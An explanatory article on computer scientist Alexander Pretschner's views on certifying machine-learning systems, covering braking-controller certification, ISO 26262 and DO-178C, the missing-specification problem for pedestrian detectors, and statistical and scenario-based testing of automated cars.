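# Alexander Pretschner on certifying AI and machine-learning systems

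## Who is Alexander Pretschner, and what does certifying a safety-critical system involve?

Alexander Pretschner is a computer scientist who holds the Chair of Software and Systems Engineering at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He also chairs the scientific directorate of fortiss, Bavaria's state research institute for software-intensive systems. He is the founding director of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) and chaired its board from 2019 to 2026. He works mainly on software testing and information security, which led him to ask how anyone could certify a system that contains machine learning. Certification here means that a responsible body formally confirms that a system, or the process that produced it, meets stated requirements. It matters most for safety-critical systems whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a car's brakes or an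 aircraft's flight control.

In *Creating socially compatible technology*, a fortiss interview from bidt's early days, Pretschner explained how his two institutes differ: fortiss does purely technical research, while bidt looks at technology from the side of the social sciences. At bidt, he and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin led a project on ethics in software development. Its main product is a scheme called Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes (EDAP), which has programmers revisit ethical questions in every two-week cycle of work. According to a bidt press release, Pretschner handed the chair to the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer on 1 April 2026 and stays on the board. He also co-founded OneTutor, a company that grew out of an AI tutor for students at TUM.

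### His views on AI, risk and innovation

Pretschner set out his general attitude to AI most fully in bidt's *Research, enlighten, shape*, an undated portrait of him. A photograph from 2019 and a reference to fortiss's ten years of work suggest it dates from 2019 or 2020. He says there that AI is one tool in the software engineer's toolbox, though a very powerful one. He found the public debate about it "rather exaggerated" and the talk of robots taking jobs "a bit hysterical". The writer adds, in paraphrase, that he brings people back down to earth when they imagine AI taking over the world. The portrait gives no argument of his for this, so it is unclear whether he thought such scenarios impossible, very remote, or merely a distraction from nearer problems.

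The nearer problems he named are technical. Data are often too poor to use directly. Engineers also have systems learn from examples what is already known from equations in physics, such as those for gravity, and he wants ways to combine the known equations with the learned rules. In the same portrait, he says that learned systems normally lack a clear specification, which makes them hard to test.

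Pretschner insists that a human being must always decide whether something happens. He sees responsibility as shared among engineers, company managements, operators, users and society at large. But he also warns that a society that rules out too many possibilities in advance because they might do harm loses their benefits too. He prefers to weigh the benefits and harms case by case, and he trusts society to deal with difficulties as they arise.

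That trust makes more sense for some harms than for others. A city can notice that short-term lets are emptying its centre of tenants and then change the rules, but the purpose of certifying a braking system is to find faults before the first car leaves the factory. Pretschner seems to draw a similar line. *Engineering responsibility*, the text of a talk he gave in Brussels on 24 March 2021, is about doing the right thing in advance. In it, he doubts that the programmers of Airbnb or Bitcoin should have foreseen the distant effects of their work. Yet he says that engineers should perhaps not write the shutdown software in diesel engines or software that picks out Uyghurs in pictures.

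His later statements mostly confirm the portrait, though he sounded less dismissive of fears about jobs in *Technik eröffnet völlig neue Möglichkeiten* ("Technology opens up entirely new possibilities"), an Akademie Aktuell interview of 30 April 2020. He did not expect robots to take every job, but he called the fear that machines will replace people partly justified and gave supermarket cashiers as an example. He still described himself as rather optimistic. The interview came too soon after the portrait to be evidence that he had changed his mind.

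Pretschner has also objected more strongly over the years to treating AI as a special case. Speaking to Manhart for *Wir müssen möglichst alle Menschen mitnehmen* (2022) ("We must bring along as many people as possible"), he called it wrong and problematic to concentrate on one part of software development such as AI. He thought the difficulty lies in how people apply a technology. He accepted that some laws need work, including the EU's data protection regulation, but was surprised at the naive belief that the state only has to regulate for all to be well. The closing slide of his *Ethical Software Engineering By Design* (2022) has the same tone: "Let's not overdo it though".

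ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not obviously change his view. He and three fellow directors of bidt wrote about it in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. According to bidt's *FAZ guest article about the language AI ChatGPT*, they argued that machines cannot take on responsibility, that someone must check what they produce, and that careless checking could lead to civil or even criminal liability. They also said that new legal requirements might be necessary, alongside softer rules such as etiquette and voluntary commitments. His most recent public remarks on AI, from a May 2026 webinar described in OneTutor's *18 months of an AI tutor*, are about teaching. He does not return to the idea of AI taking over in any of these later statements. The evidence that he dismissed it is a single paraphrase from before ChatGPT, so quoting it as his judgement of today's systems would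 be a mistake.

### What he has said in public about certification

A limited search in German and English found no parliamentary hearing, interview or newspaper article in which Pretschner focuses on certifying AI, though one may exist. His comments on certification come from talks about ethics. The fullest source is the 2021 Brussels talk, where he spends several paragraphs weighing whether to certify products, engineers, projects or whole organisations, and favours certifying how developers work.

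Two of Pretschner's later slide decks, one from 2022 and one from a lecture in Vienna, *Software Can Do Wrong* (2023), list four candidates for certification (product, individual, process, organisation) without choosing among them. On the closing slide of the 2022 deck, he names individuals, organisations, and systems "or development processes for a system". The slides alone don't show how he ranked these options by then. None of the ten titles on his bidt profile page, *Prof. Dr. Alexander Pretschner*, is about certification; most concern ethics in software development or data at work. The research papers he has co-written on testing, including the testing of automated driving, are separate evidence that bears on certification indirectly.

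Other people at fortiss have written much more on the subject, and their statements are easily mistaken for his. fortiss' *Artificial intelligence* presents VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German standard for the trustworthiness of autonomous systems whose development fortiss led, under a headline claiming that AI quality is now verifiable. A 2024 notice on the science news service idw describes fortiss's work on certifying AI in aviation, which until then had lacked suitable procedures for complex AI. Harald Rueß of fortiss co-wrote the white paper *Safe AI* (2022) with Burton. In Brussels, Pretschner mentioned the VDE standard as one of the approaches that go in the right direction, but he did not repeat the headline's claim.

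### Certifying a braking controller

Conventional certification is easiest to understand on a system without machine learning, such as an anti-lock braking controller in which programmers wrote every rule by hand. When a driver brakes hard on a wet road, a wheel can stop turning while the car is still moving, and the car then slides and no longer responds to steering. The controller reads a speed sensor at each wheel and reduces brake pressure on any wheel that is about to lock.

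The engineers begin with hazards, the ways the controller could hurt someone. It might fail to release a locking wheel, so that the driver loses steering, or release the brakes when no wheel is locking, so that the car does not stop. For each hazard, they judge how bad the outcome would be and how often the situation arises.

From the hazards they derive requirements. The usual measure of how close a wheel is to locking is its slip,

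s = (v − ωr) / v,

where v is the speed of the car, ω the rate at which the wheel turns (in radians per second) and r the wheel's radius. A freely rolling wheel has s = 0 and a locked one s = 1. A requirement might then read, with invented figures: if s exceeds 0.2 while v is above 2 metres per second, open the release valve of that wheel within 10 milliseconds; otherwise keep it closed. This is a specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. "The car should brake safely" is a reasonable wish, but no engineer could test against it.

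Next the team traces every requirement to the code that implements it, which reveals any missing functions. The team also traces every line of code back to a requirement, because code that nobody asked for is suspicious and probably untested.

The next step is testing. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second on wheels with a radius of 0.3 metres, and one wheel turns at 50 radians per second. Its rim moves at 15 metres per second, so the slip is 0.25 and the valve must open within the specified 10 milliseconds. At 60 radians per second the slip is only 0.1, and the valve must stay shut. A test oracle is whatever is used to decide whether a test's output is right or wrong. Here it is a line of arithmetic plus a stopwatch, and it follows directly from the specification. For other systems the oracle may be an older version of the program, a simulation, or an expert who judges the recording.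 In the bidt portrait, Pretschner likewise describes testing as a comparison of actual behaviour with target behaviour.

A controller can pass every such test and still be dangerous, because the specification itself can be wrong. On loose gravel or deep snow, a locked wheel may stop the car sooner than a rolling one because material piles up in front of it, and a threshold of 0.2 would then lengthen the stop. The formula can also fail because most cars estimate v from the wheels instead of measuring it directly. If all four wheels begin to slip together, the estimate becomes wrong just when the controller should respond to the slip. An experienced team finds such problems in the hazard analysis or on a test track, since comparing code with requirements will not reveal them.

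Finally, an assessor reviews the file. Assessors seldom repeat all the work. They tend to pick a hazard and trace it through requirement, code and test to a result, asking who checked each step and whether that person was also its author. The file holds two kinds of evidence. Product evidence is about the finished controller, such as test results, track measurements and perhaps a mathematical proof that the valve command always arrives in time. Process evidence is about how the team built it, such as the minutes of the hazard analysis, review records and the history of changes. Process evidence is more indirect, because a team can hold every meeting and sign every form and still get the threshold wrong. But product evidence also has gaps, because no team can test every combination of speed, road and wear. Records of a careful process give some reason to trust the controller in the untested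 cases.

### ISO 26262 and DO-178C

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, meaning safety from the malfunction of electrical and electronic systems. It was first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Engineers grade each hazard on three scales: severity of injury (1 to 3), exposure, or how often the driving situation occurs (1 to 4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avert the harm (1 to 3). A table converts these grades into a safety integrity level from A to D, based on their sum: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. A controller that releases all four brakes at motorway speed would score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives level D. The level determines how strict the methods for design, review and testing must be, and how independent the assessor must be. Even at level D, the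 assessor may work for the manufacturer, provided that the department that built the product has no control over the assessor's management, resources or decisions.

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, does similar work for aircraft software. Its levels run from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Engineers must derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The slip rule has two conditions, slip above 0.2 and speed above 2 metres per second, so it needs three tests, one in which both hold and one for each condition failing alone. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination,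 so the method stays practical but leaves most combinations untested.

The two industries differ in who confirms that a system meets the standard. An aviation authority such as the American FAA certifies the aircraft and can review the software records in the process. In the car industry, as Pretschner described it in Brussels, the pressure comes from liability. If someone brings a claim, the manufacturer must prove that it developed the system according to the accepted standard, and is liable if it cannot. He pointed out that this standard came from the industry itself and judged it quite successful overall, but gave no accident figures or other evidence. *Certification of AI* (2020), a statement from acatech, Germany's national academy of engineering, uses "certification" more strictly, to mean confirmation by independent parties. Under that usage, an assessor employed by the manufacturer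 would be a doubtful case.

Work under either standard starts with written requirements. Without the slip rule, the braking team would have no requirement to trace its code to and no expected result to compare its test results with.

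## Why does a missing specification make learned systems hard to test?

A tester of the slip rule can use a line of arithmetic and a stopwatch to tell whether the valve behaved correctly. Pretschner argues that testers of learned systems usually have nothing comparable. In the bidt portrait, he says that comparing actual with target behaviour is very difficult for data-based AI because "normally there is no clear specification of the target behaviour". He also says there that engineers let systems learn from examples because the direct relationships are sometimes too complicated. Together, these passages imply that engineers often turn to learning because they cannot write down the desired behaviour, which leaves testers without the description they need to judge a result.

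On this argument, the main difficulty is the missing specification, not the size or opacity of neural networks. An engineer who could follow every internal step of a detector would still find it hard to test if nobody could state which outputs were right. Pretschner's word "normally" allows for exceptions. For example, if a team trains a network to imitate a slow physics simulation, the simulation can serve as the test oracle because it gives the right answer for any input.

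Pretschner's 2025 slide deck *Will generative AI replace software engineers?* describes a specification more exactly, as a function f that limits the outputs O for the inputs I, written f(I) ⊆ O. Engineers make it precise by splitting the inputs into classes and stating the permitted outputs for each, so that f(I₁) ⊆ O₁, f(I₂) ⊆ O₂ and so on. They can then implement the function with an algorithm or a machine-learned model. For the slip rule, I₁ contains every case with slip above 0.2 and speed above 2 metres per second, so anyone who knows the slip and speed can tell whether a case belongs to it.

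For a pedestrian detector, I would be all possible camera images, I₁ the images that show a pedestrian, and O₁ the outputs that mark the pedestrian in the right place. Nobody has a rule that sorts images into I₁ by their pixel values, so f(I₁) ⊆ O₁ only looks as precise as the slip rule. If such a rule existed, the team could program it and would not need a learned detector.

### "Detect every pedestrian"

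Suppose a team tries to make this requirement checkable, starting with distance. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall fills 34 pixels of image height at 50 metres (1.7 × 1,000 / 50), but fewer than 6 at 300 metres, where even a human may see only a smudge. So the team adds "within 50 metres". Someone behind a parked van may have only a shoe in view, so the team also adds "at least half visible". But the detector could then meet the requirement while missing a child whose head has just appeared between two cars, which is one of the cases that matter most. The requirement must also exclude a life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster and include a person dressed as a bear for carnival. The team can write "a real human being, however dressed", but this only restates the goal, and a tester still has no way to judge a doubtful image.

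The word "pedestrian" is also hard to define, as *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) shows. The paper, by a working group from aerospace, rail and car companies and French research institutes, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges for certification, alongside others such as robustness and explainability. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead fixes that, but the dictionary then defines "person" using "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches a precise term. The working group accepted that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It matters more where machine learning is useful, because there the requirement is about a human and the system receives only an image. Better detectors since then have not removed this difficulty, because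 it lies in language.

### What labelled images can settle

A team can test a detector on labelled images. People mark the pedestrians in, say, 10,000 pictures, and the team counts how often the detector agrees with them. Each label gives the expected result for one image, but the labels together do not amount to a rule, because many different rules fit all of them. If none of the pictures shows anyone in costume, a detector that recognises a person in a bear costume and one that ignores them can get identical scores. The team can photograph someone in a bear costume and ask a person to label the picture, and a human can serve as the oracle for almost any new image in this way. But somebody has to think of taking the picture, and two labellers may disagree in doubtful cases. How far a good score on one sample supports claims about other images is a statistical question.

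Tests can reveal faults before anyone has a full specification. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes simulated tests of a pedestrian detector that varied conditions such as pedestrian size and weather. In 25 baseline runs, the detector was unreliable for both adults and children. Further runs showed that it failed systematically on children. In 50% fog, with five runs for each group, it consistently missed the children and sometimes detected adults late. Testers can recognize these failures without a definition of "pedestrian". The runs were few and the detector was poor, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems. Still, engineers can learn from each failure which condition the requirement omitted, and add it.

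Delseny and colleagues went further: they wanted engineers to treat the dataset as part of the specification, because examples may be the only way to convey what a system should do, and to hold it to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues likewise wrote that a specification must now cover the data and the learning process. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the trained model as a specification learned from data, so that a system can misbehave even when its code is correct. Taken literally, that would make testing pointless, because whatever the model did would be correct by definition.

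A dataset is a better candidate for a specification, but it meets the definition only for the images it contains. Any wrong labels also become errors in the specification, and testing against the dataset cannot reveal them. If the labellers overlooked people in wheelchairs, a detector that also overlooks them will pass. Pretschner's complaint about poor data is therefore more serious than it sounds in the portrait, where he does not connect it with the missing specification.

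Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for, and Delseny and colleagues left open how engineers should find it. An assessor cannot trace a neural network's weights back to requirements, as the braking team could with every line of code.

### Combining equations with learned rules

Pretschner wants to combine known equations with learned rules. Doing so could partly make up for the missing specification, but he offers no method in the portrait.

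Suppose a learned detector estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and ordinary code then decides whether the car must brake. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is 7 + 14 = 21 metres. A tester can check this part as strictly as the slip rule. If the team had trained one network to go straight from images to brake commands, the network would have had to pick up the equation from examples, and nobody could have tested it separately.

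Known physics also provides some checks on the learned part. If a detected pedestrian seems to move 5 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, that is 50 metres per second, which must be an error however "pedestrian" is defined. But a detector that never reports the pedestrian passes this check. The equations reduce the part of the system that has no specification, but they don't cover the part that required learning.

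### Do testers need a complete specification?

Engineers already write partial specifications, so a critic could doubt that testers need complete ones. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), for example, contains a requirement that the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away, under a defined set of conditions. The requirement specifies the distance and conditions, but whoever labels the test images must decide what counts as a "pedestrian" and what counts as "near".

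An analysis of the whole system can also produce a numerical target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives one for a learned detector of airfield signs. Failures to confirm a sign must average fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system confirms a sign when the detector finds it in at least three of five images. If misses were independent, the detector could miss the sign in 2.7% of images and still meet the target. However, fog that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in all five. If the detector always missed either all five images or none, the permitted rate would fall to 0.02%. Such a target limits how often a detector may fail, but a tester still has to decide what counts as a failure, which is easier for a standardised sign than for a pedestrian.

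A specification is also easier to write when a learned component outputs a measurement, because "accurate" can then mean "within a given number of metres". *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes how engineers turned requirements for an aircraft's perception system, which includes learned components, into logical formulas and analysed them against a model of the system.

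Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, share Pretschner's complaint that learned modules lack specifications, and they derive one from the safety of the whole vehicle. Take a cruise control that follows another car. Let x be the true state, including the gap to the car ahead, e the environment, such as fog or rain, and h(x, e) the learned module's reading. The engineers first work out a set R of safe states that the car would never leave if its readings were perfect. A perception contract M then assigns to each true state a set M(x) of tolerable readings, on two conditions:

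- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e under consideration, the reading h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R, if the controller acts on any reading in M(x), the car's next state is again in R.

If the true gap is 30 metres, the contract might permit any reading from 24 to 33 metres (again invented figures), because the car stays safe when the controller acts on any reading in that range. A simulator supplies the true gap, so a tester using one can check a reading by comparing numbers.

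Nobody knows the true gap on the road, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. They infer which states could have produced a reading and let the controller act on the riskiest of them. They learned this reversed contract from 5,000 pairs of states and readings, collected in three hours of simulated driving. Then they ran 54 scenarios, combining three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 ended safely with perfect readings, but only the nine in clear weather did with the learned module. The other five kinds of weather were deliberately extreme. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened those runs by 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the inferred set. On data that the team had not used for training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

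This weakens Pretschner's argument for components that measure something. A team that cannot describe every image of a car can still state how much error in a distance measurement is acceptable. But the guarantee holds only if the module conforms, and 91.2% would be a poor basis for certifying a car. The method also requires a list of the objects that matter, which for the cruise control contains only the car ahead. On a city street, someone would have to decide what belongs on the list, and cases like the poster and the bear costume would again be a problem.

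A more radical reply is to place the requirements on the whole vehicle and ignore how the detector labels objects. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) points out that scenes with many different detections can lead to the same action, while a single missed object can change it. The number of detection errors is therefore a poor guide to danger. Requirements on the vehicle also resolve the bear costume case, because the car must not hit any solid object of that size.

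Yet "avoid collisions" needs extra clauses too. The car in the earlier example needs 14 metres to stop even without any delay, so braking cannot prevent a collision with someone who steps out 5 metres ahead. The requirement therefore has to be limited to avoidable collisions. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag may cause a crash behind it, so someone must specify when braking is unjustified. The car should also let a person waiting at a crossing go first, which requires it to tell people from posters. Requirements on the vehicle remove many awkward cases, but some judgement about what the car is looking at remains. This leaves a weaker version of the argument. Without a complete specification, testers can still find many faults, but they cannot derive a verdict for every case from a written rule. This is compatible with Pretschner's own description of such testing as very difficult.

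### AI-written proofs

AI has made it much easier to check software when a specification exists. Formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has a stated property, used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

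The project automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI"). Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved, in about 180 million lines, that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The proofs cover 239 entry points and apply within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. A crash is a fault in almost any program, so the project could specify this property without knowing what each library was for. Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux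 kernel follows its published standard, so the specification already existed in that case too.

Nobody has a comparable property for recognising pedestrians. Similarly, Wayne (2026) argues in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that nobody can prove that an app recognises birds without a formal version of the human notion of a bird. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck because proofs are now easier to produce. They write for a firm that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but Anthropic's project fits their view.

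Pretschner doubts that AI could write the missing specification. In a guest article for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* titled "AI will not replace software engineers!", he argues that someone must still "express what exactly users want" in a form that software can use, according to bidt's summary, *FAZ guest article on the role of AI in software development*. He says an AI could only guess at these needs from its training data. The summary is undated, but it probably predates April 2026 because it calls him chairman of bidt's board.

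In a lecture abstract, *Why GenAI Won't Replace Software Engineers* (2025), he adds that people often cannot state the requirements at the start because they fully understand what they want only while building the system. This makes learned and ordinary software look more alike than the portrait suggests, since many ordinary projects also begin without a specification. But a programmer eventually has to commit to explicit rules, which a tester can question, whereas a training run can finish without any.

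There is some evidence that AI can guess a missing specification well. Logic bugs are faults in which a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs and concludes that the simplest worked best. To find such a bug, a model must infer something about what the developers intended. But it has their code to work from, and a human still has to confirm that the inferred rule is the one the developers wanted.

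Easier proofs make Pretschner's idea of combining equations with learned rules more attractive. Whenever engineers can replace part of a learned component with explicit code, AI may now help to prove that part correct. This applies to the stopping-distance calculation in the pedestrian example and, provided that the engineers have a good mathematical model of the car, to the correctness condition in a perception contract. But a team can only estimate from tests how often conformance holds, because it depends on how the learned module responds to real streets and weather.

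## How much can statistical testing prove about a learned system?

Suppose a learned pedestrian detector makes no mistake in n tests. It may still fail sometimes in use, because a system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

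So 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the detector fails less than once in 1,000 cases. The same rule works for hours of driving. To show that a car has a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours, a manufacturer needs about 300 million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take more than three years. If one dangerous failure occurs, the required total rises to about 474 million hours.

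The rule assumes that the tests represent real use and are independent, that the system and its operational domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) stay the same, and that testers notice every failure. Each assumption can easily fail. If the 3,000 tests are images from 30 videos, and the detector gets each video entirely right or entirely wrong, the team has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. After a software update, all earlier test hours are evidence about an older system, and testers learn little about driving in snow from tests on dry motorways. Without a clear specification, testers may also overlook failures. If they notice only one in ten, n tests with no observed failures put an upper bound of 30/n on the true failure rate.

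### Have the testers seen every scenario type?

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), by Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, with Pretschner as last author, cites an earlier estimate that testing automated cars by road driving alone would take 6.61 billion kilometres on German motorways. To avoid driving that far, Pretschner's research group, like many in the field, prefers to simulate scenario types, which are classes of similar traffic situations such as another car cutting in. Testers then need to know whether their list of types is complete and whether they have tested each type enough. The paper addresses only the first question.

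Hauer and colleagues treat collecting scenario types as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers someone must buy to complete an album. With N equally common stickers, the expected number is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or about 225 for 50 stickers. The last missing sticker alone takes 50 purchases on average. Scenario types are not equally common, so the rarest ones largely determine how many draws are needed. A type that makes up 0.1% of all scenarios needs about 2,995 random draws for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

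To apply this, engineers sort recorded driving into types and calculate how common each one is. They then add a hypothetical unseen type with an assumed probability p_new, and scale down the other probabilities so the total is still 1. A computer draws random scenarios until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The results show how many samples give a chosen probability, such as 95%, of seeing every type. If the engineers already have more samples than that and no unknown type has appeared, they can stop collecting.

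The table shows the samples needed for 95%, with the simple formula for a single rare type in the last row.

| Known types | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Formula for one type | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

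Only the six-type city distribution comes from real driving data; the other three are fictional. In most cases, the simulation gives the same result as the formula because the hypothetical type is much rarer than the rest. The 30-type city distribution differs because it already contains fifteen very rare types, and waiting for all of them takes longer than waiting for one. The two motorway figures for 0.00001 are about 11% above the formula. Hauer and colleagues do not explain the gap, though the higher figures err on the side of collecting more data.

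In the main example, engineers have 50,000 motorway samples and need 46,561 for a 99% chance of finding a type that occurs with probability 0.0001. Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no such type is missing. Strictly, the calculation shows only that a missing type would have had a 99% chance of appearing in the samples. An expert who was 90% sure beforehand that the list lacked one such type should still put the chance that it is missing at about 8% (0.009 / 0.109).

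For a type ten times rarer, the engineers would need 512,982 samples. A fleet that goes through a million scenarios a day would still meet such a type about ten times daily. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that p_new is hard to choose in advance. They also warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios, and that their method assumes independent samples. An hour in a traffic jam can produce dozens of samples that are nearly the same.

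The result also depends on how engineers define the types. The paper mentions kangaroos as an example of a single new object that can challenge a driving system. If the list contains "animal on the road", a kangaroo is not a new type, so the list can be complete even if nobody has tested the system with a kangaroo. Software can group the recordings instead, but certification authorities may find its groups harder to interpret. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) later took up the same problem in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, asking whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the operational domain.

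### Searching for demanding scenarios

Even with a complete list of scenario types, testers still have to choose which cut-in or lane change to simulate. Hauer and Holzmüller (2019) propose a search method in *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* ("Scenario optimisation for validating automated and autonomous driving systems"). They take their definition of a good test case from an earlier text by Pretschner, who is not an author of this paper. By that definition, a good test case can reveal potentially faulty behaviour. In such a test, a correct system comes close to the limits of safe operation and a faulty one crosses them.

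For a lane change, the engineers fix some features, such as a two-lane motorway, and give ranges for others, such as the speeds of nearby cars and the gap between them. Each choice of values is a concrete scenario. A fitness function scores the system's behaviour in each simulated scenario, for example by its safety margin, which is the smallest distance it kept from another car minus the required safety distance. Suppose the first three scenarios leave margins of 18, 11 and 25 metres. A search algorithm varies the second scenario because its margin is the smallest, finds a margin of 4 metres, and continues from there. If it finds a scenario with a margin of −2 metres, it has found a fault, because the system came 2 metres closer to another car than the required distance.

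Hauer and Holzmüller assume that a system is safe throughout a scenario type if the worst scenario that a search finds there is safe. This is risky for a learned component, because the search relies on results from nearby scenarios to find the worst one. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, note that a learned model can work on three or four inputs and fail on another that lies among them. A search could easily miss such an isolated failure. Hauer and Holzmüller themselves say that testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults.

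The method partly avoids the problem of missing specifications, since required distances can serve as the test oracle without anyone describing the right behaviour in every situation. But a car could score well by never changing lanes, so testers can also search for the largest gap that the system refuses to use.

In *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* ("Tests for automated and autonomous driving systems"), Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) object to a proposal, then under discussion in industry and certification bodies, to replay recorded drives as standard tests. They write that a good test for a VW Beetle is not automatically a good test for a Ferrari. Suppose a recording shows that a lane-change assistant cuts in too close to the car ahead. The engineers make the assistant more cautious and replay the recording, but now it stays in its lane, so the test no longer checks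 the distance it keeps while changing lanes.

They conclude that replaying recorded drives is no better than random testing and that testers must generate new tests for each system. They think recordings are mainly useful for checking the list of scenario types. They consider generated scenarios a sound basis for arguing about test quality and completeness, which matter for certification. But they list unsolved problems: the scenario types or their parameters may be incomplete, a heuristic search may miss the worst case, and the simulation needs good models of the car and its surroundings.

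Their argument is convincing if the aim is to find faults. If the aim is instead to estimate how often a system fails, resembling random testing is an advantage, because the 3/n rule requires a random sample of real use. Pretschner and colleagues accept that random tests may complement systematic ones, but do not say how to combine the two into an estimate of risk.

### Why hard tests do not measure the failure rate

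Suppose a car fails once in a million scenarios in ordinary traffic, which makes up 99.9% of all traffic, and once in 100 in the remaining 0.1%, which is hard. Its overall failure rate is about 11 in a million. A test set of only hard scenarios would give a failure rate of 1 in 100, about 900 times too high. A hard test set can also make a car look safer than it is. For example, staged emergencies at night would not reveal that the car brakes for shadows on sunny days.

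Testers can correct for this if they know how common each scenario type is. The overall failure rate is the sum of wᵢθᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of type i in real traffic and θᵢ is the failure rate within that type. But a search picks the worst cases within each type, so the failure rate it finds there is not θᵢ. Testers can estimate θᵢ from the search only if they know how much more often it picks each scenario than real traffic would produce it.

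In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) compare scenario-based testing with mile-based testing, in which a car meets scenarios as often as they occur in traffic. In their simplest model, one fault affects a share q of real scenarios, and engineers repair it perfectly once a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)ᵗ. If testers instead run tᵢ tests on each scenario type i, and each test has a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault, the expected rate is q∏ᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ, where the product covers all scenario types.

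Suppose the fault occurs in only one type, and testers divide 5,000 tests equally among 50 types, which gives each type 100. If the fault affects 2% of cases of its type, it escapes all 100 tests with a probability of 13%. If that type makes up only 0.1% of traffic, 5,000 random tests would miss the fault 90% of the time, so scenario-based testing is far better. If the type makes up 20% of traffic, random tests are almost certain to find it. In general, scenario-based testing wins in this model when the faulty type makes up less than 1/n of traffic, where n is the number of types. (Zhao and colleagues reverse the direction in one sentence about the opposite case, but their equations support this reading.)

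Finding many faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Pretschner and his co-authors allow for this in their idea of a good test, because they count a fault's likelihood and severity as part of the test's cost-effectiveness. But a fitness function that only measures distance does not account for how often a scenario occurs.

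Simulation adds another uncertainty. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but for this simulator the confidence is only 83%. An improved simulator meets the requirement, and 50,000 further simulated scenarios then give a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. That range applies only to the simulator, and the 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with anything from about 1.8% to 5%. A tolerance of two percentage points would also be useless for failures as rare as one in 100 million hours. Zhao and colleagues accept that testing alone cannot demonstrate such reliability and want to combine it with prior knowledge about the system.

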